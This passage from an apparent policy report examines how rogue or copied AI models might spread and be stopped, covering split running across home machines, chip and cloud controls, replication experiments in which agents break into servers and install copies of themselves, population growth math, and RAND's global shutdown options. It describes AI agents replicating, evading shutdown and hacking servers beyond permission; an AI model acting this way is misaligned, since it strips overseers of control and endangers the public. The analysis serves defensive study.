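People can also split a running copy across many sites, but it then runs much more slowly. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which would fill 65 gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If each card were in a different home, every token would have to pass through all 65 machines in turn. If each step between homes took 50 milliseconds, one token would take 3.25 seconds and a reply of 1,000 tokens about 54 minutes. An agent that had to write a million tokens to finish a task would need more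 than five weeks. The machines could work on many tasks at once, but each would run too slowly for an attack that depends on speed.

### Protecting whatever a copy might attack

Defences in the wider world don't require anyone to find the copy or know who is running it. Repairing a flaw in a web browser protects its users from any model or person trying to exploit that flaw. Laboratories that make DNA to order can check what a customer wants to build, and banks can look for fraud, whatever software the customer used. These measures already exist, though they are uneven, and they don't depend on the model's size.

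Defences against copied models depend on defenders acting first. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The developers had published the fixes in Firefox's code but had not yet sent them to users as an update. A published fix can therefore help attackers until users receive it. Software companies can shorten that delay, but a hospital with old equipment may never receive the update.

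| Measure | What it reaches | Where it stops working | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip sales and rental | New chips, and companies from listed countries | Copies that need only a few chips | In force in the United States |
| Cloud checks on customers | Copies on rented machines | Orders of a few servers, and any copy on private or stolen machines | Partly in force; broader checks proposed |
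| Chip location checks | Data-centre chips that have the mechanism | Models that run on older chips or home computers | NVIDIA is introducing checks for some customers; the legal duty is a bill |
| Remotely controlled licences | New chips that require a permit | Models that run on older chips or home computers | Proposed |
| Defences in the wider world | Any attacker, human or AI | No size limit, but they cover only known dangers | In use, unevenly |

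Four of the five assumptions no longer hold at this stage, since the model has many copies, many operators, unknown channels and users who already have it. The hardware measures still depend on a weak form of the assumption about place. The model doesn't have to be in one place, but the chips that can run it must stay in relatively few places.

### Copies that keep themselves going

So far, a person has wanted the copy to run. In 2024 METR described what it called "rogue replication", in which AI agents keep themselves running without anyone's permission. The process has four steps:

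1. A capable model starts running outside its developer's control, by any of the three routes.
2. Its agents obtain money or computing power.
3. They use these to start more copies.
4. The copies evade attempts to shut them down, so the population survives even when people stop some of its members.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that by the fourth step, nobody has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere the copies run.

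A hosted agent can misbehave on the internet without copying its own weights. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the models behind them were still running on OpenAI's chips, and OpenAI could stop them. An open-weight model doesn't have to escape, because anyone can run it on a computer and instruct it to spread.

The second step depends partly on cost. If an eight-chip server rents for $40 an hour, a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro running on one would have to earn about $350,000 a year to cover the rent. A model that ran on a single older chip at $2 an hour would have to earn about $17,500. Agents that took over other people's servers would pay no rent, but they would risk losing each server when its owner noticed.

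Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade provide the most direct evidence on the third step. In test networks, agents broke into a server, installed a working copy of a model there, and in some runs had that copy attack the next server. A model with 27 billion parameters, running on one chip, succeeded in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. In one demonstration, it spread through servers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

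The researchers had made the targets easy, with one known type of flaw each and no defences, and had told the agents to spread. So the experiment measured ability, not inclination, and says little about well-defended servers. Success also fell along the chain. Another model, with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 19% of first attempts, 9% of second steps and 6% of third steps. The chance of completing all three at the first try would be about one in 1,000:

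0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

But a real agent could keep trying, and newer models do much better. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, installed a working copy of the open-weight model in 6% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. These results make earlier reassurance look dated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) had judged GPT-5 well below the ability needed for replication, because it could finish only half of software tasks that took about two and a quarter hours, and replication seemed to require weeks of work. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about AI acting alone.

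Companies have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic once listed it among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but removed it in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

Whether a population sustains itself depends on how many new copies each one starts, on average, before someone stops it. If 100 copies each start 0.8 new ones, the population dies out after about 500 copies in all. If they each start 1.2, the twentieth generation has about 3,800 copies:

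100 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500

100 × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 3,800

Defenders can therefore end the growth by keeping the average below one, which is much easier than stopping all of 1,000 copies at once. Customer checks, software repairs and quick removal of infected servers could all help. The average may change over time, though. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that the copies best at avoiding detection or earning money would outlast the others, so a population that survived for long would become harder to remove.

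### Switching off the internet

If local measures such as cutting power to a data centre failed, governments might consider global ones. Vermeer (2025) examined three for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considered only global measures that the United States might carry out alone and quickly against an AI that threatened human survival.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

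15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

The pulse's effect on computers is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal walls, similar to many data centres, would cut the pulse to about a tenth of its strength. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the AI, and people would need electricity to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and respond with their own weapons.

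Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people at first, but hospitals, banks, emergency services and power companies all rely on it. Vermeer considered three approaches:

- The largest network companies could stop directing traffic. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and many are foreign.
- The authorities could shut down the 13 root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
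- Workers could disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet. There are over 1,500 such buildings and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest buildings and the main cables would disrupt most traffic, but some would find other routes.

Even a complete success would only slow the AI's spread. The existing copies would keep running, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet to coordinate.

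Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs, which would either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt for its copies and delete them. He thinks such programs are more likely to work, partly because they could use whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its resources. But nobody has built them, and a program free enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

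He concluded that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should put more effort into prevention and into plans agreed before a crisis. Governments would also have to work out what they were facing. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, the players acting as senior American officials found that their response depended on knowing who was behind the attack.

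The size of the model would largely determine whether a global measure was worth considering. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis think it is relatively straightforward to shut down an AI confined to data centres, but are unsure whether this is possible once it has spread to personal computers. A rogue copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need powerful servers to work at a useful speed, so investigators could look for them and cut their power one site at a time. Governments would have the strongest reason to switch off the internet if a capable model could run on a home computer, but such a model would also be the most likely to survive the shutdown.
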